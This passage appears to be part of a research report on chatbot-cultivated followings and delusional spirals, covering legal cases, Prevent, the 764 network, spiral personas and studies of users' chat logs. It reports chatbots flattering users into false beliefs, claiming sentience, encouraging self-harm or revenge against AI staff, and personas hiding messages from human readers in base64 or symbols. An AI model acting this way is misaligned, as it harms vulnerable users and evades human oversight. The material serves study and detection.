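| Maland's death | Teresa Youngblut | Plea of not guilty. The judge set a further hearing for 23 November 2026 |
| The Maryland arrests | LaSota, Zajko and Blank | State trial on trespass, gun and drug charges, postponed twice and then set for October 2026 |
| Possessing guns as a fugitive | LaSota | Federal case. Plea of not guilty |

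Leatham and Dao face an unusual charge over Borhanian's death. Under California's felony murder rule, prosecutors can hold attackers responsible for a death that their crime led to, even if the victim of the attack fired the shot. The case paused when Dao's lawyer said Dao was not fit to stand trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims*. LaSota's lawyer also asked for her fitness to be assessed in March 2026. In November she was preparing to represent herself in the federal case, according to Fenton (2026), in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent herself in Maryland federal prosecution*.

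The prosecution's account of the Zajko killings leaves open who shot the couple. The district attorney accuses Michelle Zajko, but the San Mateo Daily Journal quotes him as saying that if she did not pull the trigger, she was "certainly aligned with those who did". Investigators believe that LaSota and Blank travelled with her to Chester Heights that day and that all three left their phones in Vermont. When prosecutors announced the case against Zajko, neither LaSota nor Blank had been charged over the deaths.

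In Vermont, the police record is in dispute. Prosecutors first charged Youngblut with weapons offences, then in August 2025 with murder, which could bring the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, reports that her lawyer has since argued there are reasons to doubt the officers' accounts of the shooting. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) adds that the defence had waited 18 months for evidence and feared that material on officers' personal phones could be lost. In September the judge told both sides that she would now supervise the exchange of evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*). Anyone who relies on police files for this group's history should therefore expect parts of it to change at trial.

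### Southport, where the police had the name

In the British case, the authorities already knew of the attacker. On 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and tried to kill ten other people. He pleaded guilty in January 2025, and a judge sentenced him to life with a minimum of 52 years. Teachers had referred him three times to Prevent, the government programme that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists.

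Prevent begins with a worried professional. Since 2015, the law has required schools, health services, councils and prisons in England and Wales to watch for people who might be drawn into terrorism. A referral normally goes through these stages:

1. A teacher, doctor or other person reports a concern to the council or the police.
2. Police officers check that the person is not already part of a terrorism investigation, and gather what other agencies know.
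3. They judge whether the person is at risk of being drawn into terrorism. If not, they close the case or pass it to another service.
4. If so, the case goes to a Channel panel, a meeting of local agencies under a council chair, which can offer help such as mentoring.
5. The person may refuse. For a child, a parent usually has to agree.

The police handle several thousand referrals a year, so most of the work is deciding which to close. Rudakubana never reached a Channel panel. His school first referred him in December 2019, when he was 13, after he had looked up school shootings on its computers. The second referral, in February 2021, concerned posts about the Libyan dictator Muammar Gaddafi, and the third, that April, followed his reading about a jihadist attack at London Bridge. The three referrals do not amount to an ideology, and only someone who considers them together would see signs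 of a lasting interest in mass killing.

A Home Office review in February 2025 found that officers had followed much of the procedure but had closed the case too early, giving too much weight to the absence of a clear ideology and too little to the repeated referrals. A misspelling of the subject's surname may also have made the earlier records harder to find. The problem of scattered files can therefore arise even within one programme that uses one database.

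Other agencies knew of more direct signs. At 13 he had told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill someone, and he had taken a knife to school. In March 2022, police found him on a bus with a knife after his family reported him missing. He told them he wanted to stab somebody, and they took him home. An arrest would have allowed them to search the house. When officers searched it after the murders, they found the poison ricin and an al-Qaeda training manual.

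The public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, took evidence from these agencies in 2025. Its first report, in 2026, concluded that the attack could have been prevented and that no agency had taken ownership of the risk he posed. Each had a narrower job: Prevent looked for terrorism, mental health staff for a treatable illness, and the police for an immediate offence. An agency could feel it had acted by referring a case, even when the recipient thought the case belonged elsewhere. Rudakubana's parents also withheld what they knew about his weapons, and did not tell the police when his father stopped him from taking a taxi to his old school a week before the murders.

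David Anderson, a senior lawyer who reviewed Prevent's handling of the case, recommended in July 2025 that the programme accept people who are fascinated by extreme violence even if they have no discernible ideology. The recommendation makes sense for a boy who had been referred three times and had a knife. It is harder to apply at a first referral, because a great many teenagers look up school shootings and the inquiry had reason to trace only the one who became an attacker. The same caution applies to the February 2026 shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, where police had also had earlier contact with the attacker.

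Institutions could overlook a member of an AI-cultivated following in the same way. A student who writes that a chatbot persona has given her a mission has no recognised ideology, may not be ill enough for psychiatric treatment, and has committed no crime. An officer could justify closing her case. The Southport findings suggest first asking whether she has talked of hurting anyone and whether this is the first report about her.

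### How the FBI gave 764 an owner

764 is an online network with no territory or doctrine. A Texan teenager started it in 2021 on Discord, a chat service, and named it after part of his postcode. It belongs to a wider scene called "the Com", short for community, whose mostly young members gain status through crimes such as hacking, extortion and false emergency calls. Members of 764 befriend children online, obtain sexual images of them and use the images to blackmail them, often into hurting themselves on camera. The founder is serving an 80-year sentence, but others carried on under the same name and new ones.

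A local police officer is likely to encounter 764 as a child who self-harms or as a single blackmail complaint, with the offender in another country. The FBI issued a public warning in September 2023. By early 2025, federal investigators were using a new category in court papers, nihilistic violent extremism, for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society and a desire to cause its collapse. The category let the bureau's counterterrorism staff work on 764 alongside its investigators of crimes against children. The FBI reported more than 250 investigations in May 2025, involving all 55 of its field offices, and more than 350 by the end of that year.

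The category solved an administrative problem. An agent in Ohio who received a strange report about a child now had colleagues whose job was to interpret it and who could compare it with cases elsewhere. Prevent had no equivalent category for Rudakubana, and nobody had a similar responsibility for the Zizians before Maland died.

The number of investigations is weaker evidence about the size of the threat. Some of the increase must come from agents recognising or relabelling cases they would once have recorded as ordinary child abuse. An investigation also reflects only a suspicion, and the totals do not show how many ended without a charge. The definition is questionable too, because many members of 764 seem to want status or sexual gratification, which is hard to see as a plan to bring down society. A loose definition helps investigators connect scattered cases, but it also makes it easier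 to investigate people who merely say bleak things.

An AI-cultivated following would fit this category badly. Its members may adore the persona, feel hopeful about the future and have no quarrel with society except over the treatment of AI. The police could still borrow the practical part of the FBI's approach without calling anyone an extremist. One office could receive such reports from every force, and officers could record the persona's name and the exact wording of any text the person passes on. Such details can be enough to search on, as a single odd word was for the Maryland trooper.

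## What public posts and private chat logs show

Much of what such an office would need to search is on public websites, including persona names and phrases that recur in the personas' messages. The fullest survey of this material is still *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, for which Lopez looked through hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, on Reddit and a few other sites. She found and recorded cases by hand, refusing AI help because an AI might sabotage the work if things were much worse than she expected. This limited how much she could read, and she describes no sampling rule or second reader. Her survey is good evidence that a pattern exists, but it can't show how common any part of that pattern is.

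### How a public case develops

Lopez found almost nothing of the kind before January 2025. Once the boom began that April, a typical account went through the following stages. The months are approximate, because the timing varied a lot and she ordered the stages partly to make the story easier to follow.

1. Awakening (April). A Reddit account, sometimes long dormant, shows a new interest in ChatGPT. The user later reports having "awakened" an entity in it.
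2. The pair (May). The user introduces the persona on several forums about AI sentience, usually with a short preamble and a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote. Believers call the human and the persona a "dyad". The account's earlier interests fade out.
3. The project (June). The pair produce seeds and spores, the prompts and files that call up or revive a persona, or they start a forum, a chat server, a website or a campaign for AI rights.
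4. Spread (July). The chatbot now writes nearly everything the account posts, and the user posts far more often. Moderators of ordinary forums soon remove the posts, so users set up forums of their own, where two personas may hold long exchanges while their users copy and paste.

The project is the stage that could turn a believer into a member of a following, but estimates of how often people reach it differ. Lopez calls it a very consistent development. TechRepublic reports that the non-profit CivAI found a lower rate, with about 30% of the personas it tracked going on to some organised project. People with projects post more and are easier to find by hand, which may explain much of the difference.

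Some pairs tried to write messages that humans couldn't read. One method was to string together emoji and alchemical symbols. Lopez gave one such message to several AI models, told them only that it was meant for an AI, and asked for translations. Most of the translations mentioned minds that should not be confined and the value of community, but they agreed on little else, and one model denied that the message meant anything. A code this vague could convey a mood but would be useless for giving instructions.

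The other method was base64, a standard way of turning text into letters and digits that any programmer can reverse in seconds. Lopez found two personas that had switched to it mid-conversation. Errors in the text suggest that the models were encoding it themselves, without a program. When she decoded it, she was relieved to find explicit commitments to preserving life and avoiding violence. Other pairs published plans for replacing human civilisation, which she thought very silly. More worryingly, the people pasting the base64 messages back and forth may not have known what was in them, so an investigator who questioned one of them could learn nothing even from an honest answer.

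### How many people, and why the posts faded

Lopez later estimated that spiralism peaked in 2025 at about 10,000 cases across Reddit, Substack, LinkedIn, Discord and X, according to TechRepublic. She has also given a loose range of 2,000 to 10,000, so the better-known figure is her upper estimate. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users that autumn, so 10,000 cases would be roughly one in 80,000 users. If CivAI's 30% figure applied to all 10,000 cases, which nobody has checked, about 3,000 would have started a project.

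*A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026) relays reporting by The Verge that many spiralist accounts drew little or no response. Some adherents seemed to be writing more for the training data of future models than for people. The lack of response is mostly reassuring, since an account that nobody answers isn't recruiting anyone. It also means that a platform that reviews only widely read posts would miss most of this material.

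The posts began to decline in August 2025. Individual users had been recovering all along, most often after catching the chatbot in a blatant lie, but Lopez thinks the decline was probably due to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o on 7 August. OpenAI soon restored the model but retired it again in February 2026. Posts fell sharply after that too, though about half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active and devoted to the subject.

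Two declines after two withdrawals are decent evidence that GPT-4o was responsible for much of the wave. But Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism existed, so a model can produce something like spiralist posts without training on them. TechRepublic describes Anthropic research which found that emotional disclosures and philosophical talk about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from their usual assistant character, while coding and writing tasks moved them much less. This shift may explain why people who didn't know each other arrived at much the same revelation.

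### Friends, parasites or foes

Lopez offers three ways to understand the personas and thinks more than one may be true. One is that they are friends, in the sense that their messages express real wishes for company, rights and some existence after a chat ends. She estimates that GPT-4o took part in about 15.8 billion chats between April and early August 2025. Even if each chat counted for only 0.01% of a person, the total would equal 1.58 million people.

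The personas may instead be parasites, patterns of text that persist because they lead users to spread them, and that reinforce those users' false beliefs. This could happen by accident, as it does in evolution, or because the persona is in some sense pursuing a goal. Or they may be foes that use the mysticism to hide a deliberate plan, which Lopez considers less likely.

All three readings predict much the same public posts. Evidence of a consistent hidden plan across users who had never been in contact would favour the hostile reading. The messages she decoded contain nothing like that, but they are a very small sample.

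One commenter saw spiralists as sincere altruists, much like Christians sharing the Bible. Lopez replied that sincerity doesn't settle whether the relationship is parasitic. An ant infected with the cordyceps fungus might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. Another reader added that text claiming to come from a conscious being will spread better whether or not the claim is true, so one can study the spread and ignore the beliefs. The first commenter answered that this prediction already depends on a theory of how people react to claims of consciousness, and that without one, nobody could say in advance which texts will spread.

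The commenter's argument is stronger when it comes to detection. Two people may post the same symbols, one out of curiosity and the other to save someone they love, and analysts can't tell them apart without considering what they believe.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The clearest case of people acting together on behalf of a model is the campaign for GPT-4o. In August 2025, OpenAI quickly reversed its first retirement of the model, but only for paying users. When OpenAI announced the second retirement, supporters begged its chief executive, Sam Altman, to change his mind. Fortune (2026) reports that when Altman appeared on a live podcast, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. One of the best-known gathering places, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, had 48,000 users, according to The Guardian's *OpenAI retired its most seductive chatbot* (2026).

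OpenAI went ahead with retiring GPT-4o this time, so February 2026 is a better test of how devoted users react to losing a model. Fortune describes users pleading, and Sixth Tone describes them mourning. On 13 February, a user known online as SkeweredKebab held a funeral for her digital husband. She lay on the ground with a black sash over her eyes and an iPad beside her, reciting lines that she and GPT-4o had composed from their old conversations.

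People also grieve for models from companies other than OpenAI. The previous August, some 200 people had gathered in a San Francisco warehouse for a funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had withdrawn, though some of the mourning was presumably a performance. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes the eulogies.

The campaigners pursued a common aim together, and for many of them a chatbot had helped create their attachment. But they lobbied a company in public over a product it sold, as customers often do. A monitor that treated the campaign as a threat would have had tens of thousands of suspects and no grounds for suspecting any one of them in particular. If someone among them was planning to hurt OpenAI's staff, that person's public posts would probably have looked like everyone else's.

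### What the logs of 19 users contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The researchers recruited them through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people whom AI has harmed emotionally. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and one person accounts for more than 121,000 of the messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, most messages came from chats with GPT-4o.

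There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers read samples and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. They then had an AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, score every message against the codes from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages for context. A score of at least 7 counted as a match for most codes, but the codes about harm and a few others required at least 9.

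To check the AI's work, people labelled 560 of the messages without seeing its answers. The AI agreed with the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Agreement was 0.566 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the human raters scored 0.613 with one another on a similar scale. Most of the AI's errors were matches that the human majority did not find. Among 280 messages drawn at random, the AI reported 49 matches and the human majority reported 25, with 19 messages appearing in both groups. Many of the percentages in the study are therefore probably too high.

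Allowing for that, Moore and colleagues found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. This is a correlation, though, and people who are falling in love may simply talk more.

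The figures on violence and suicide are more reliable because two of the researchers read every user message that the AI had flagged as expressing violent or suicidal thoughts. They confirmed 82 of the 133 messages flagged for violence and 69 of the 81 flagged for suicide or self-harm. After suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%.

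The paper gives two rates for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts. The rate is a third of cases in the introduction and a chart caption, but 17% in the main text. The caption also gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence, so the main text may have the wrong number. Even the lower rate would mean about 14 of the 82 messages.

One user came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to die. The user, who was in love with the chatbot and felt watched, died by suicide while messaging it. The paper also quotes a man, possibly the same person, who wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he thought they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her at his side.

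After long discussions of the drug DMT and supposed discoveries in physics, another user tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. This is the closest case in the study to an AI-cultivated following, but the published summary doesn't establish that anyone joined. Even a complete log might not, since other members would appear only if the user mentioned them.

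A more basic limit is that the sample has no comparison group of contented users, who may also call a chatbot conscious or say they love it. All 19 participants had come to harm and were willing to say so, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues warn that their codes describe these 19 cases and can't sort delusional logs from ordinary ones. They suggest using the tool for broad statistics or to choose messages for a person to read.

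### Who leads whom over a long conversation

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots merely echo beliefs that users would have developed anyway. They used 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people recruited through similar channels. Their model assumed that each delusional message makes later ones more likely and that this effect fades. They estimated how strong each kind of effect was and how many turns it took to fall by half.

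| Influence | Strength of one message | Turns to lose half its force | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A user's message has a large effect on the chatbot's next reply, but that effect almost disappears within a few turns. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker but lasts longer. The chatbot's earlier replies have the largest accumulated effect, on its own later replies, because the earlier ones stay in the conversation and each new reply tends to be consistent with them.

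A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse. This is evidence that the chatbot does more than repeat users' beliefs back to them, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused those beliefs. The method shows that one thing helps predict another, and something outside the chat, such as a week without sleep, could cause both. Settling the question would require an experiment that deliberately draws people into delusions, which would be unethical.

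If the estimates are roughly right, starting a new chat should interrupt the strongest influence, unless memory or a spore restores the old text. A safety filter that judges one message at a time would also miss a slow build-up. But Mehta and colleagues consider their method unfit for diagnosis, population screening or automated enforcement, because it could easily mislabel religious or joking remarks.

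### How flattery can mislead a careful reasoner

It is tempting to assume that only gullible people end up in these conversations. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of a user who makes no errors of reasoning at all. The user weighs every piece of evidence exactly as probability theory requires, but doesn't suspect the chatbot of flattery. Each round of conversation goes like this:

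1. The user states an opinion on some yes-or-no question. The more confident she is of an answer, the more likely she is to state it.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two relevant facts.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a flattering one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and makes something up if necessary.
4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

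Suppose the user wonders whether a vaccine is dangerous, and it is in fact safe. She starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 1. A given fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards danger if the vaccine is dangerous and a 40% chance if it is safe. Each alarming report therefore multiplies her odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. After one alarming report she is at 60%. After three more alarming reports than reassuring ones she is at 77% (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or odds of about 3.4 to 1), and after 12 more she passes 99%.

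Users of an impartial chatbot rarely become convinced of a false belief, because most of the facts it gives them are reassuring. A chatbot that always flatters instead confirms whatever the user says. A user who is 60% sure of her fear is more likely to voice it than to dismiss it, so the chatbot's reply is more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it. In simulations of 100 rounds, half the users of such a chatbot became at least 99% sure of the false belief. The risk was measurably higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was flattering.

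Forbidding the chatbot to lie helps less than one might expect, because a chatbot that always flatters but never lies can still choose which facts to report. When the user voices her fear, it can pick an alarming fact if either of two facts is alarming. That happens 64% of the time (1 minus 0.6 × 0.6), although only 40% of facts are alarming. Under these settings, once she is more than about 71% sure of the false belief, the chatbot will more often push her further into it than pull her back. She reaches that point after a net three alarming reports.

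Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be a flatterer and estimates how often it flatters. This greatly reduced her risk but did not eliminate it. Her risk was highest with moderate flattery, because she soon noticed extreme flattery and stopped listening. Flattery that used only true statements was harder for her to detect than flattery that made things up.

The model shows that this can happen, but not how often. The user in the model has no friends, doctor or newspaper, and a single reliable outside source would help her a great deal. Still, the result is a good reason to look for dangerous followings among people who seem rational as well as those who seem irrational.

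Other believers may make things worse. To extend the example, suppose two users have each reached 77% with a flattering chatbot, and each treats the other's opinion as independent evidence. Their combined odds are about 11 to 1, or 92%. But both chatbots may have merely repeated the users' fears, in which case the users have learned nothing about the vaccine from each other.

### What outsiders can learn by testing a chatbot

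Researchers who can't get users' logs can run conversations themselves. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another AI model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudoscientific ideas, and research assistants graded every reply. The team tested each model both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that programmers and most automated tests use.

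The API and the website gave different results, although OpenAI describes these API versions as suitable for evaluating the website's models. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the website, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. On the website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour as GPT-4o, but it still flattered the user about once per reply. In one conversation, the simulated user reported being in an ambulance and then in hospital, apparently while still typing, and GPT-5 responded positively and did not point out anything odd.

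The results also went out of date quickly. In tests from August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the API. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the scenarios in October, the ratio was roughly the reverse. A regulator still relying on the summer results that autumn would have overestimated the problem. The audit also switched off memory and stopped at 20 turns, while the longest conversation that Moore and colleagues studied had 5,067 messages. Tests like this can show that a chatbot is prone to encouraging delusions, but they can't identify the people whose delusions it has encouraged.

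### Which signs point to a group

Most of the signs in the public posts and private logs are compatible with one person alone at a keyboard.

| Sign | Where it shows | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| An account's old interests give way to posts that a chatbot wrote | In public | One absorbed user |
| Alchemical triangles, or words such as "recursion", "resonance" and "lattice" | In public | A spiral persona, but not contact between users |
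| The same seed or spore on several accounts, or people reporting that they used someone else's | In public | A link between users |
| A forum or server with shared texts and agreed tasks | In public, unless the server is closed | A group, usually harmless |
| Encoded messages passing between accounts | In public, unless sent privately | A link between users, who may not know the contents |
| The chatbot claims to be conscious or declares love | Mostly in logs | One user's relationship with a chatbot |
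| The chatbot urges the user to recruit, hide something or move to another service | In logs | A possible start to a group |
| The user talks of killing people and the chatbot goes along with it | Mostly in logs | Danger, from one person or several |
| Different users' logs contain parts of the same plan | Only in several logs side by side | A group, even if its members have never been in contact |

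Shared vocabulary, such as the recurring words that Gizmodo lists, is the easiest sign to search for, but it is weak evidence of a group because models seem to favor such words on their own. A long word-for-word match is much better evidence because two chatbots are unlikely to produce the same passage independently. Someone probably copied it, and the earliest public copy may indicate where it came from.

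Violent intentions tend to appear in private chat logs, where other members of a group are hard to see, while the group's joint activity appears mostly on public forums, where people seldom discuss killing anyone. An investigator would usually need both sources, and could connect them by searching public sites for text from a worrying log. The AI developer has the log unless the user has moved to another service, but the search would fail if the members had never posted the text publicly.

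## Clinical reports and the accounts of families and former believers

Doctors and relatives meet the user in person and can learn things that posts and chat logs don't contain, such as when that person last slept. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who started using ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis. Within eight weeks he believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had discovered a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT kept confirming these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. Psychiatrists treated him for severe mania. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

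Østergaard treats the resistance movement as part of the delusion. But in the same months, thousands of chatbot users were taking up spiralism, a real movement, and one of them might have sounded much the same on arriving at a hospital. A doctor's next questions depend on whether she thinks of chatbot-linked delusions as separate illnesses or as something people can share.

### The case for individual illness

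Published cases usually have an ordinary medical explanation. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe "Ms. A", a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She had a history of depression, took a prescription stimulant and had just been on call with very little sleep. She recovered on an antipsychotic. The delusion returned three months later, when she was off the antipsychotic, back on the stimulant and short of sleep after a flight. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The second episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests that the chatbot was not solely to blame.

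Drug use and sleep loss appear repeatedly in these cases. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists cases from journals, news stories and lawsuits, including a 30-year-old with no earlier psychiatric incidents whose crisis involved severe sleep loss and more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours. People have long had delusions about new technology, so some of these patients might have had a delusion about something else at another time. Pierre and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but they don't think it explains Ms. A's first episode, in which the chatbot helped build the belief.

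Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients in a Danish psychiatric service for mentions of chatbots. They judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of those patients, or about one in 1,400, most often by worsening delusions. This is probably an undercount, since staff could write down only what came up in conversation, and the search could not find anyone outside psychiatric care. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a literature review, adds that some patients mention that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. The review also stresses that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the published reports can't prove causation.

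*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond hospital records and analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Two clinicians coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. The pairs agreed on whether the person had delusions in only 71% of reports. The final count was 102 people with delusions, of whom 47 believed that an AI was conscious. More than half of the users who reported on themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. These findings are compatible with a new hazard for people who were already vulnerable, although people who volunteer reports of harm are unusual users.

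Psychiatrists have good reasons to treat such patients one at a time. Ms. A needed sleep and a change of medication, and finding other people who hoped to reach dead relatives would not have helped her. Patients also say more if they trust that it will be kept confidential. About a third of the people with delusions in the Human Line reports believed that someone was persecuting them, and a psychiatrist who asks such a patient for the names of associates could easily make things worse.

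### The case for a collective phenomenon

Pollak and colleagues regard the clinical cases as sentinel events, a public health term for single cases that reveal a wider problem. They think a narrowly medical view misses the much larger number of people who have had a milder version of the experience. In a separate essay, Pollak (2026) admits to making this mistake by concentrating on people who had lost touch with reality, when far more were reporting revelations without coming close to meeting the criteria for a diagnosis. Some of those people have since found one another. A scholar of religion would recognise their shared symbols, mutual reassurance and missionary work, and wouldn't expect members of a new religion to be ill.

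Psychiatry has a concept for shared delusion, *folie à deux*, in which a person with a delusion passes it on to someone close. Doctors have traditionally treated it by separating the two. Pollak applies the idea to a user and a chatbot. The comparison is limited because millions of other people also use the chatbot, so separating one user from it may cure that user without helping the others.

Shared symbols are limited evidence of a movement, because people can arrive at similar ideas independently. In the 1970s the neurologist Norman Geschwind described patients with temporal lobe epilepsy who wrote at enormous length about religion and the cosmos and always felt on the edge of a revelation. They hadn't learned this from each other. Pollak and colleagues make this comparison, and suggest that human minds may tend to fall into this state for many different reasons. They also cite evidence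 that some language models drift towards themes of awakening and cosmic significance when left to talk to one another.

They are cautious about organisation too, and find some coordination within the online groups but "little emergent order". They also describe a possible future that would work against followings, which they call atomisation, in which each person becomes so attached to a private AI that ties to other believers weaken. Pollak doubts that things will go that far and expects "microcults" instead. Some would consist of one user and one chatbot, which is not a following. Others would gather around a chatbot that imitates an influencer, so that each fan could talk to the guru alone at any hour. Pollak acknowledges that this is speculation.

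### What a clinic's records would miss

Suppose a following has 200 members and 5% of them end up in hospital (both numbers are invented). If those ten patients live in different cities, ten hospitals each see one patient with strange beliefs. The other 190 members, probably including whoever runs the chat server, never see a psychiatrist. Clinicians would record each patient's sleep, mood and medication, but probably not the persona's name or the file the patient used to revive it, so even a researcher with access to all ten sets of notes might not notice the connection. A patient could also recover in hospital and then return to a chat server where the other members still believe.

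The Human Line reports give some idea of how much happens outside clinics. Only 55 of the 185 mention that the person saw a health professional, and 39 mention a hospital admission. The real numbers are probably higher, because a report may leave out a visit or an admission.

A third explanation, between separate illnesses and a movement, is that users who don't know each other can develop similar delusions from one badly adjusted model, just as a hundred strangers can get food poisoning from one restaurant. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

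| Evidence | Separate illnesses | Common exposure to one product | A group |
|---|---|---|---|
| When episodes begin | Scattered, often after lost sleep or a change of medication | Bunched after a model update | Bunched after an invitation or a shared text |
| Wording | Mostly personal | Similar vocabulary | Long identical passages |
| Contact between patients | None, or only after recovery | None, or only after recovery | Before or during the episodes |
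| Projects | One person's own | Similar, but run separately | A common one |

Useful data exist for only the first row. In most of the 86 Human Line reports that give a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and introduced memory across chats in April, so the timing favours common exposure. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and the reporting form went online in August 2025, when people were likely to write about something recent.

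The reports contain almost nothing about contact between believers, mainly because nobody asked. The form for relatives has 13 items, including age, country, which chatbot the person used and whether they became isolated, but none about other believers. The Human Line also removed names and other identifying details before sending the reports to the researchers at King's College London. This protected the people who had given the accounts, but it also meant that the researchers could not check whether two of them had used the same server. It would help if the form also asked whether the person was in touch with others who shared the belief, and whether they had used a prompt or file that somebody else wrote. A doctor can get much of the same information by asking, "Who else knows about this?"

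The last two rows need to be read together, because a persona could divide one plan among strangers who never had any contact.

### How cases reach the Human Line Project

The project began on Reddit in 2025. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach whose relative had spent three weeks in hospital after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, searched the site for similar stories and invited the people who had posted them to fill in a Google form. According to NPR, he messaged about 25 people in the first week. About ten replied, and six of the replies described a death or a hospitalisation. A determined amateur can therefore find severe cases quickly, but these replies can't be used to estimate how common such cases are, because people who write on Reddit about a relative's chatbot use have usually had something go badly wrong.

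The collection had grown to nearly 250 cases by about the end of 2025, according to Harrison Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. The latest count, from a May 2026 BBC investigation republished by Hiru News, is 414 cases in 31 countries. Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife* reports that the BBC itself confirmed only 14 cases of people who said they had experienced delusions.

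News coverage brings in many of the cases. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer who thought he was teaching all language models to feel empathy, saw Allan Brooks, a founder of the support group, on CNN and recognised his own conversations. The Pulitzer Center reports that Jim, who had never had psychosis before his conversations with Grok, came across an article about Brisson. The number of cases counted therefore rises with publicity as well as with harm. The count also depends on a small organisation that Brisson pays for. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that he thought his savings from earlier businesses would last about another year and a half.

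Moderators of the support group, which has about 200 members on Discord, meet each applicant on a video call before admitting them, because people in the middle of a delusional spiral used to get in and post long AI-written messages about it. Brisson and Brooks say they have most success with people who already have doubts. Brooks also finds scientific delusions easier to end than spiritual ones, since a supposed breakthrough in mathematics can turn out to be wrong. His own belief that he had broken the world's encryption collapsed after he took it to Google's Gemini chatbot, but nobody can refute a revelation that way. The group is therefore likely to hear least from committed spiritual believers, who most resemble members of a following.

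### What former believers and families report

*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people from one online community who said they had been through such a spiral. The interviews started in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. The sample had grown to 15 by April 2026, but the published findings cover only the first nine.

Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role-play or grand theories, treating the chatbot as an intellectual authority. Several came to think it was alive. Some sought patents, publicised their work or contacted outsiders. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, reports that one participant thought the Tao was speaking directly to them and had given them a job to do. Some rejected their families' concerns.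 One participant intended to keep using chatbots because they were too productive to give up.

Yang and colleagues do not list joint work with other believers among their themes. They studied nine people from one community, so the omission is weak evidence of how common such work is.

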